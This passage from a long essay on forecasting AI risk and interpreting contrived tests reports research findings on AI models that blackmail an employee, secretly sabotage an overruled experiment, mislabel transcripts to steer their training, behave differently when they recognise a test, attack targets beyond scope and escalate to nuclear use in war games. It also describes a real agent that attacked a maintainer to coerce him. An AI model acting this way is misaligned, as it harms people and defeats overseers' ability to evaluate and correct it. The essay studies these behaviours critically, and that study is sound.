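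Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps to get a low probability that people frozen after death will be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities were all conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them very unlikely. He agreed that it is really hard to imagine several surprising steps and fully take them in, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he defended the method, which businesses use to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product, and he thought it worked much better for them than guessing the final figure. Businesses can measure each of those steps many times, but nobody can do that for an AI takeover.

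Carlsmith had anticipated the objection too. He accepted that his premises gave a lower bound, and added a percentage point or two for other routes. He also tried a version with three premises, which again gave about 5 percent, but he doubted this showed much because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that refusing to divide a claim into parts can hide how many things must go wrong for it to be true.

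Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report wanted to break the problem down differently. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI called 5 percent "much too low". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Soares treats catastrophe as something any of several failures could cause. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objected that the report asks what it would take to reach a catastrophe, rather than what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The difference can be large. If lasting safety requires five achievements, each with a 0.8 chance given success in the earlier ones, the chance of reaching it is only 0.33.

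*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that lists of routes have the opposite weakness. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10 percent chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If the right figure for each route was 3 percent, the answer should have been 26 percent. People who are reluctant to give figures as extreme as 3 or 97 percent will get too high an answer from a list of routes and too low an answer from a chain.

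People are likely to overrate a detailed story when they judge it as a whole, because of the conjunction effect, but they may underrate it when they judge it step by step. If the chain gives 3 percent and a direct question gives 10 percent, the organiser can't assume that the true probability lies in between. She can ask those who said 3 percent which routes they left out, and those who said 10 percent which step's probability they would raise. Keeping the chain to three or four steps also helps, since each extra step requires people to imagine one more surprise.

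### Choosing which conditions to ask about

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Philip Tetlock and three colleagues point out that policymakers need more than a single probability. For a government, an estimate that Iran has a 30 percent chance of openly acquiring nuclear weapons would be far less useful than knowing how lighter or heavier sanctions would change that figure. But "the list of conditionals is endless", so somebody has to choose which ones to consider.

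The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found, has tried to make this choice systematically. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and related subjects and 3 superforecasters. They asked first for the probability that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and then for earlier events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would change that estimate considerably. Each interviewee arranged two to five of these events in a tree showing how much each would raise or lower the risk. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, which eight superforecasters judged.

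They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. Suppose she puts the risk of extinction at 2 percent. One possible event has a 1 percent chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 30 percent. Another has a 40 percent chance and would raise it to only 4 percent. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 1.7 percent if the first doesn't happen and to 0.7 percent if the second doesn't. Her average change is about 0.6 percentage points for the first question and 1.6 for the second, so the second question is more informative, even though the event would raise her estimate less.

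The team compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular ones from forecasting websites, and 9 of the 13 scored higher than all 10. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Even the best question would remove only about 6 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty. That question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would fail to respond effectively.

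Another high-scoring question, similar to the running example, is whether by 2050 developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI after it shows power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking or copying itself. An agency could use questions like this to choose premises for exercises, because it is worth preparing to interpret an event that would change many people's minds.

The study was small, and participants made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. All of them were either experts who were very concerned about AI or superforecasters who were relatively sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether differences between the groups came from their opinions about AI or their skill at forecasting.

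FRI also brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together to find out why they disagreed. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups would mostly change their minds in response to different events. The concerned group gave most weight to questions about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics gave most weight to the development of lethal technologies and to demonstrations of harmful AI. Theoretical arguments typically did not persuade them, but they said they would update if they saw real systems do dangerous things. An invented demonstration in an exercise should therefore not change sceptics' estimates, even if it is more vivid than many real ones.

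Forecasters can also learn from each other's trees. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that forecasters take someone else's breakdown of a problem and fill in their own probabilities, as the reviewers did with Carlsmith's premises.

### When a condition is evidence but not a cause

McCaslin and colleagues required only that an event in a tree change the forecaster's estimate of the outcome, not that it cause the outcome. That is enough for a warning sign, but a government choosing a policy needs to know what effect the policy would have, and a conditional probability can misstate that effect.

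Suppose a government is considering a pause in advanced AI development and asks forecasters for the probability of a catastrophe with and without one. Countries are much more likely to agree to a pause if AI has already done something frightening. The forecasters therefore treat a pause as evidence that AI has turned out to be dangerous.

In the table below, AI has a 20 percent chance of proving dangerous. A pause halves the risk whether AI is dangerous or not.

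| | AI proves dangerous (20%) | AI proves fairly safe (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe with a pause | 15% | 0.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | 30% | 1% |

A pause happens in 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16 percent of futures, and in three quarters of these AI is dangerous. The probability of catastrophe given a pause is therefore

0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 0.5% = 11.4%

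AI is dangerous in fewer than one in ten of the futures without a pause, and the probability of catastrophe in those futures is 3.8 percent. Someone who read these two figures as the effect of a pause would conclude that pausing triples the risk.

To find the effect of a pause, the forecasters have to hold the danger fixed. If governments paused in every future, the risk would be 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 3.4 percent. If they never paused, it would be 6.8 percent. The first pair of numbers is conditional on whether a pause has in fact happened, while these two are estimates of what the risk would be if governments were to pause or not.

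An organiser who wants the second kind of answer can say why the pause happens. For example, the instruction "Assume that governments agree to a pause next month, with no new incident and no new evidence of danger" removes most of the hidden information. But such a pause is unlikely, so forecasters may wonder whether the governments had a secret reason for it. It is safer to ask separately about a world where AI has proved dangerous and a world where it hasn't, each with and without a pause, and then combine the answers as in the table.

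P(F | S) needs the first kind of answer, because an escape is evidence of weak safeguards. But when the agency considers a new monitoring rule, it should ask what the rule would change. Otherwise, forecasters could associate the rule with the emergency that prompted it, since agencies might well adopt such rules after an escape.

### Forecasts for 2026 and their condition

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast of AI that can replace the best human AI researchers assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it doesn't account for the chance of one. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance of such AI in 2027 without a slowdown, a 10 percent chance with one, and a 25 percent chance of a slowdown. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 63 percent.

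The condition may also be evidence about how fast AI is progressing. If fast progress makes a slowdown more likely, learning that 2027 had passed without one would be some evidence that progress had been slower. A reader should decide whether she is predicting what will happen if nobody intervenes, or what she would believe if she learned that nobody had.

The same forecast shows how hard it is to update on a surprise. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in timelines. Then METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been historically, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters'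 model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November.

They responded by keeping only the model's simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In these futures, the median date for AI that can replace the best researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median moved later. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

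Filtering is conditional reasoning done by computer, and it has a weakness much like the one Yudkowsky describes in people. The futures left after filtering still share the model's assumptions, and a result the model gave such a low probability is a reason to doubt those assumptions. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no strong conclusions. They based their final forecasts on several methods and other evidence, which was sensible given how badly the model had done.

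They also called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, so they hope the condition their forecast depends on won't be met. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. If they pause and no takeover occurs, that won't show that the warning was wrong.

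### Forecasts that nobody can score

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. If an agency collected 100 such forecasts, and each condition had a 2 percent chance of occurring, it could expect to score about two of them. If the authorities failed in both cases, the result would be consistent with a P(F | S) of 0.7 and would hardly rule out 0.4. Forecasters would learn almost nothing about their mistakes, and careless ones would risk little.

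Even when the condition occurs, the wait can be very long. FRI has posted four of its most informative questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, each paired with the question about human extinction. The series, *Conditional Trees* (2024), runs until July 2100.

Reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements, provides feedback sooner. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends it for questions about catastrophes. It gives forecasters a reason to take care over questions that may never have an answer. But it rewards agreement, so it can't detect an error that the whole group shares. If everyone in the group had just played the same exercise, they might all correctly predict one another's inflated estimates.

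An organiser might instead rely on people who have done well on ordinary forecasting questions. Tetlock and colleagues tested how far such a record can be trusted in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1997, they asked 34 forecasters, 11 of them experts on the spread of nuclear weapons, how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The experts' estimates averaged 5 percent for the next 10 years and 11 percent for the next 25, while the others' averaged 13 and 18 percent.

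In 2022, the researchers scored these forecasts against what had happened, and then as if a nuclear war had broken out. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, and a logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. Lower scores are better on both.

| Outcome | Brier score, experts | Brier score, others | Log score, experts | Log score, others |
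|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

The experts did better than the others in the real world and worse in both imagined ones because they had given war a lower probability. Tetlock and colleagues call this a logical truth, and it applies equally to AI. In every year without an escape, forecasters who put the risk at 0.1 percent will look more accurate than those who put it at 3 percent, even if 3 percent is closer to the true risk.

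Rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons had the opposite effect, slightly increasing the experts' advantage. But these were ordinary forecasts, and nobody in 1997 had estimated what would follow *if* Iran got the bomb. The study therefore shows how much a forecaster's reputation depends on which rare events happen, but not how well people make conditional forecasts.

It also gives another reason to avoid coarse scales for rare events. The forecasters had to answer in multiples of 0.1 and were told to round anything closer to 0 than to 0.1 down to 0. Of their answers, 65 percent were 0.

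An agency can get some of the missing feedback by replacing the rare condition with a common one. Intruders already rent cloud computers with stolen accounts, so forecasters could predict how long cloud companies will take to close the next 50 such accounts and check their answers within weeks. The agency could also run a drill in which staff place a harmless program on rented computers and try to get it shut down at night. Neither test measures how a capable AI agent would resist. But if the forecasters expect a shutdown within 2 hours and it takes 30, their P(F | S) is probably too low.

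## Interpreting tests of AI models in contrived situations

A drill with a harmless program can show how fast people react, but not whether an AI agent would try to escape if it had the chance. To study that, researchers use red-team tests, in which they try to provoke failures. A tester puts a model in an invented situation that contains a conflict or a temptation and records what the model does. For example, the model might learn that its operators are about to replace it.

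The tester assumes the situation, just as the organiser of an exercise assumes a premise. But the test gives the model only an opportunity to escape, whereas the exercise's story includes the escape itself. If the model then tries to copy itself onto rented computers, the attempt is evidence about one of the steps that lead to an escape.

### Three claims that a test might support

People draw three different conclusions from such tests:

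1. The behaviour can occur. One clear case is enough to establish this.
2. The behaviour occurs at a certain rate in situations like the one in the test. This takes many runs, and several versions of the story, because a small change in wording can change the rate.
3. The behaviour will occur in ordinary use. This also depends on how often such situations arise, and on whether the model acts the same way when they are real.

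The formula from the running example connects the rate in the test to the rate in use. If C is the kind of situation in the test and B is the behaviour, then

P(B) = P(B | C)P(C) + P(B | not C)P(not C)

The test estimates P(B | C), the probability of behavior B in situation C. It doesn't estimate P(C), the share of real tasks in which that situation arises. Suppose that a model resorts to blackmail in 80 percent of test runs, that one real task in a million puts it in a similar situation, and that it never blackmails anyone otherwise. A company whose models carry out 50 million tasks a day should then expect about 40 cases of blackmail a day. If only one task in 10 billion is like the test, the company should expect one case every 250 days. The test result is the same under both assumptions, so it can't be used to tell which is correct.

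Tasks that don't resemble the test can matter more than those that do, because there are so many of them. If the model blackmailed someone in one in a million of its other tasks, that would add 50 cases a day.

### Anthropic's blackmail study

The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent pursues its own aims against its instructions. Each model played an assistant with an objective at a fictional company. It could learn from emails that an employee who stood in its way was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more extreme version, the models could let an executive die.

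Anthropic called the set-up of the extreme version "extremely contrived". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points to an acknowledgement in the blackmail study's supplementary material that the story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The results are excellent evidence that models from five companies could resort to blackmail, and fairly good evidence of how often they did so in this story. They give almost no information about ordinary use, because hardly any real assistant has only one way to reach its goal and access to a compromising secret.

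In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later attributed the behavior to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and so had not taught the model how to behave as an agent with tools. They think the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the contrived premise itself contributed to the high rates.

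They also found that a model can improve on the test without improving much elsewhere. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its average misalignment rate on three such tests from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well on these tests and better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. This suggests that the model had learned something more general from those conversations.

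According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company now reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the original study. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, and Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Haiku 4.5. In its system card, quoted by Willison, the company explained that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so its behaviour might not be representative of real extreme situations. Later Claude models did not train on such scenarios, so their scores are better evidence, provided that they don't also recognise the test.

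In a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in other invented workplaces. In one, a research agent at an AI company objects to an experiment, and its team overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. None of the other ten models interfered secretly in 200 runs, although many of them interfered openly.

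Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking. They adjusted the story while testing it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a model with a low rate may not have been tested on a version that would lead it to misbehave. Also, with only twenty runs, a model that never misbehaves could still have a true rate of up to about 16 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence interval.

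In one real incident, a volunteer project rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer responsible to pressure him into changing his mind. This shows that an agent can try to coerce someone outside a test. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other agents had their code rejected and didn't respond this way.

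### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, to early claims that apes could learn language. In the 1960s, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

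Some critics think many studies of scheming rely on anecdotes, leave out control conditions, lack a clear theory and exaggerate their findings. One popular anecdote is that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online and lied to him. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

The most useful suggestion is to keep the conflict in a test and change the story. Suppose a tester tells a model to recommend dessert A, then lets it learn that dessert B is better. A model that wavers between the two is doing much the same as one that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down, but nobody would treat the choice of dessert as a danger to humanity. If models waver equally in both tests, the shutdown story makes the finding sound more alarming without adding anything to it.

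They also compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage doesn't predict his behaviour at home. The comparison is weaker for agents, because an actor knows when the play is over, while an agent that treats its work as a drama can still send real emails.

The main reply to such criticism is that nobody can study a rare failure without arranging its conditions. If one task in a million creates conditions in which a model fails one time in ten, a researcher would have to read about 10 million ordinary transcripts to expect a single case. If she creates those conditions herself, she can expect one case in every ten runs. Lynch and colleagues want such cases so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards before agents gain more authority.

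This is a good reason to run contrived tests, but not to treat the rates they produce as predictions or to leave out a control condition, which is often easy to add. Lynch and colleagues included one when they asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

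Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of cases when told that developers would use the label to train future models not to refuse, and in 16.7 percent when told that they would train against behaviour labelled "compliant". The transcripts were the same both times, so the stated consequence caused the difference. The experiment can't show how often models mislabel transcripts in real training, but it identifies a cause that developers can look for.

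Testers can also make the premise less extreme. *AM-Bench* (2026) has 35 scenarios set in seven industries where companies already use AI, including finance, healthcare and law. It adds no further pressures, so that any misbehaviour would be a response to the threat itself.

### When a model recognises the test

Human players know the story is invented, but testers usually prefer that the model not know. OpenAI uses "metagaming", a term from tabletop games, to describe a model's reasoning about oversight or grading outside the story. An implausible premise makes metagaming more likely, which can change the behaviour the tester is trying to measure.

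Models now often mention that they may be in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. In 2026, the evaluation company Apollo Research found a rate of 41.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra at very high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate at maximum effort was 50.6 percent.

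OpenAI published these figures in its safety documentation for Astra. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing. METR (2026) had a similar concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

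Counting only the cases where models write that they are being tested probably underestimates how often they recognize tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model does not always say when it is aware of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. According to the website Live in the Future, a new method used by Anthropic found unspoken recognition in Claude on 26 percent of coding benchmark problems but in less than 1 percent of real conversations.

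If a model can recognise a test without saying so, a low rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 percent of test runs, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the runs as tests, it misbehaves in 2 percent of the rest, but if it recognises 95 percent, it misbehaves in 20 percent of the rest. A tester who counts only the runs in which the model writes that it is being tested could mistake the second case for the first.

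Researchers have tried to find out how much a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing that recognition inside the model. Lynch and colleagues report that when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 percent. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes similar increases in misbehaviour in some other cases. The rate of 0 therefore depended partly on recognition, though 7 percent is still far below Claude Opus 4's 96 percent.

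Other findings are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research finding that changing a model's awareness of a test could make its behaviour better or worse, depending on the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

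A model that recognizes a contrived situation can also look worse than it is. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a model may behave unusually well if it thinks someone is testing its alignment, but if it thinks only that its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people. In a majority of their runs, most of the models in that investigation considered whether the internet services they reached were simulated.

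The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But a model that too readily concludes that a real environment is simulated is dangerous even if it would never knowingly harm anyone. The institute noted that in past security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before exceeding their scope.

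In a different test, modelled on a real incident, OpenAI found that Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time. Astra thus exceeded its scope 0, 0.4 or 12 percent of the time, depending on the story and the instructions. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should say which situation it came from.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Telling a model that it is being tested for alignment can make it less willing to start a war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to order a war. He varied five features of the war, including its chance of success and its civilian casualties. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and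 every model's average fell.

The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 when it was included. Chupilkin tested only one very direct sentence, so the result doesn't show what subtler hints would do.

In longer games, models play out a whole crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that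 model was told it was an accident.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of these games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever withdrew or accommodated its opponent, even under severe pressure. Claude won all of its games against other models when there was no deadline but only a third when there was one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three quarters. A short game with a deadline would therefore have made GPT-5.2 look stronger, while a longer game without one would have made Claude look stronger.

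League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results from their own game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, but the models avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons against each other only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the models' own dispositions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute it to training data, which they think contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. Both could be right, since an objective might bring out behavior the models learned from their training data. League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times, and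 acknowledge that they can't distinguish between the explanations from their results. Their game also let players describe their moves freely, while Payne's offered a menu.

Researchers could separate these influences by running one game in four versions, with or without a set objective and with either a menu of moves or free-form ones. If the models escalated only in the two versions with an objective, the menu would not be the cause. Repeating all four versions with models trained on different data would help test Panda and Reddie's explanation.

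A game's rules can also make escalation the winning move. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons. If it launches them in the final round, it wins outright and its opponent can't retaliate. A model that launches may simply have understood how to win. The researchers kept the rules and the game's history fixed and changed only the language of the prompt. This lets them compare languages, but a launch rate from such a game would be a poor guide to a model's advice in a real crisis.

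People may escalate in games too, so researchers need human players for comparison. Payne cites an experiment with a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. This comparison is better evidence of a difference between models and people than any number of games played only by models. The models were also highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

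*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on language models in open-ended war games, describes serious war gaming as a way for experts to explore the implications of strategic decisions and learn from experience. For example, if a model in such a game mistakes an accidental attack for a deliberate one, officials have found a weakness to investigate before they let the model advise anyone.

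None of these games can show how likely a war is, because each begins with a crisis and puts a model in charge. Suppose that such a crisis has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, and that leaders would consult a model in 20 percent of such crises. If consulted, the model recommends using nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. Its recommendation persuades leaders who would otherwise have held back 2 percent of the time. The model then adds this much to the yearly risk of nuclear use:

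0.01 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.000038

That is about 1 in 26,000. The games provide evidence only for the 95 percent figure, and only for a model acting as a leader. Halving that figure would halve the answer, but reasonable estimates of the other three numbers could easily differ tenfold. A defence ministry could get a more relevant figure by testing the model in the role it would actually have, as an adviser that is free to recommend doing nothing and has no game to win.

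## Debriefing participants and reporting the results

Human players go back to their jobs with whatever the exercise taught them or made them feel, whereas a language model that has played a nuclear power usually starts its next conversation with no memory of the game. People who weren't there read the organiser's report. Adler titled his account of playing a rogue AI *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. When a player says something like this, the organiser needs to find out what changed and why.

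The facilitator should begin the debriefing by ending the supposition, because players who have assumed an escape for two hours may not notice that they still are. The facilitator could say, "You can now stop assuming that an agent has escaped. We chose that event to test the shutdown, and our choice isn't evidence that it will happen." The facilitator should then reveal which events came from the script and which from dice rolls. Before anyone discusses the exercise, each player should write down an estimate of P(S), the probability of an escape, so that the most senior person's number doesn't influence everyone else's.

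Organisers should record their own estimates too, ideally before the first run. Otherwise they will have to rely on memory if someone later asks, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did, how running the exercise changed their views.

### Telling learning from inflation

Suppose a player's P(S), her probability that an agent will escape, rises from 2 to 8 percent. The organiser can ask her what she learned. A fact can justify the increase only if it is true outside the story, she hadn't already taken it into account, and it is relevant to P(S). "Some cloud companies don't check who their customers are" could qualify. "The agent was patient and cunning" doesn't, because the designers made it so. "No agency can order a shutdown at night" may be true and important, but it is relevant to P(F | S), the probability that a shutdown fails after an escape.

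People can easily learn about an event's consequences without learning anything about its likelihood. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants spent six or seven minutes working with an AI system to write a story about a future problem in their own lives. In one experiment, the problem was a cyberattack on satellites. About a third of participants' substantive comments on what had worked were about how much they relied on satellites without realising it, for instance to pay by card. They had learned about what an attack would do, but that is no reason to think an attack more likely.

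A relevant fact may also justify a smaller change than the player made. In odds, 2 percent is 2 to 98 (0.020) and 8 percent is 8 to 92 (0.087), so her odds have risen by a factor of about 4.3. By Bayes' rule, a fact justifies this only if she would be 4.3 times as likely to come across it in a world where an agent will escape as in one where none will. Lax identity checks make an escape easier, but they could well exist in both worlds. If she would be only 1.5 times as likely to come across them in the first world, her odds should rise to 0.031, a probability of about 3 percent.

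The organiser can also check whether her probabilities for a complete set of futures still add up to 100 percent. Passing this test proves little, because she could have exaggerated the chance of an escape and cut the other probabilities to fit.

Asking again after a month helps in a similar way, because alarm may fade in that time while a fact about identity checks will probably still be true. But people forget facts, and the confidence that comes from explaining something can also last, as it did for a week in one of the explanation experiments. So the organiser should ask again for her reasons as well as her number. If she still says 8 percent but can't remember why, the organiser should give the number little weight.

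### A study with two scenarios

None of these checks shows what the same player would have thought after a different story. To find that out, an organiser can randomly assign people to two scenarios that point in opposite directions. A small study could work like this:

1. Ask 80 officials privately, "Out of 1,000 futures like ours, in how many does an AI agent copy itself onto rented computers outside its developer's control within three years?"
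2. Assign 40 of them at random to a scenario in which an agent escapes, and 40 to a contrary scenario in which an agent tries to escape and monitoring stops it. Seat them at tables of ten, and give every table the same briefing time and the same background facts.
3. Repeat the question as soon as play ends, and have everyone list the facts that affected their answer.
4. Remove anything that came from the scripts, check the remaining facts, and give each group the other's list. Then ask again.
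5. Ask a last time after a month, without showing people their earlier answers.

The contrary scenario has to be believable, since the firefighter experiments suggest that an implausible alternative does little to counter the first story. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a ready-made one called "Plateau", in which AI reaches technical limits and ends up limited to narrow uses. But models in that scenario still struggle with basic reasoning tasks in 2026, so an organiser would have to rewrite the opening for players who know what models achieved that year.

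The averages below are invented.

| Average P(S) | Before | After playing | After swapping facts | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape scenario | 2.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Contrary scenario | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

After playing, the two groups had moved in opposite directions. Some of the gap could reflect learning, because the groups may have found different facts. When the groups swapped facts, half of the gap disappeared. The other 3.5 points remained even though everyone now had the same facts, so the most likely cause is the story each group had played.

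The officials in the contrary group raised their estimate from 1 to 2.5 percent after reading the escape group's facts. They had never played through an escape, so the increase suggests that some of those facts were worth knowing. However, their own story may have made them too optimistic, so the organiser can't simply adopt their number. A third group that read both lists of facts without playing either scenario would help show what the facts alone justify.

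The organiser also has to allow for chance. Suppose that individual changes in P(S) typically differ from their group's average by 8 percentage points (the standard deviation). With 40 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × 8 × √(2 ÷ 40) = 3.5 points

The gap of 7 points is well outside this margin, but the gap of 3.5 is on its edge and the gap of 2 is inside it. The true margin is wider, because people at the same table influence one another. If a tenth of the variation in players' changes comes from which table they sat at, the margin grows to about 4.8 points. The organiser could then report that the scenarios had moved people apart, but would need more tables to say how much of the gap remained after the swap.

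One participant can also skew the average. If someone in a group of 40 goes from 2 to 90 percent, the average rises by 2.2 points, so the report should state how many people's estimates rose, fell or stayed the same. Estimates from before the exercise matter too, because even experts start from very different positions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. With the earlier estimates, an organiser won't conclude that the exercise made a group worried when it was worried already.

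### What researchers have measured with AI audiences

The following studies measured how audiences' opinions about AI changed after a talk, an argument or a story. Only some included questions about probability, and none used the design described above or tested a tabletop exercise.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a conversation of about 35 minutes in which he raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly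 permanent and severe disempowerment.

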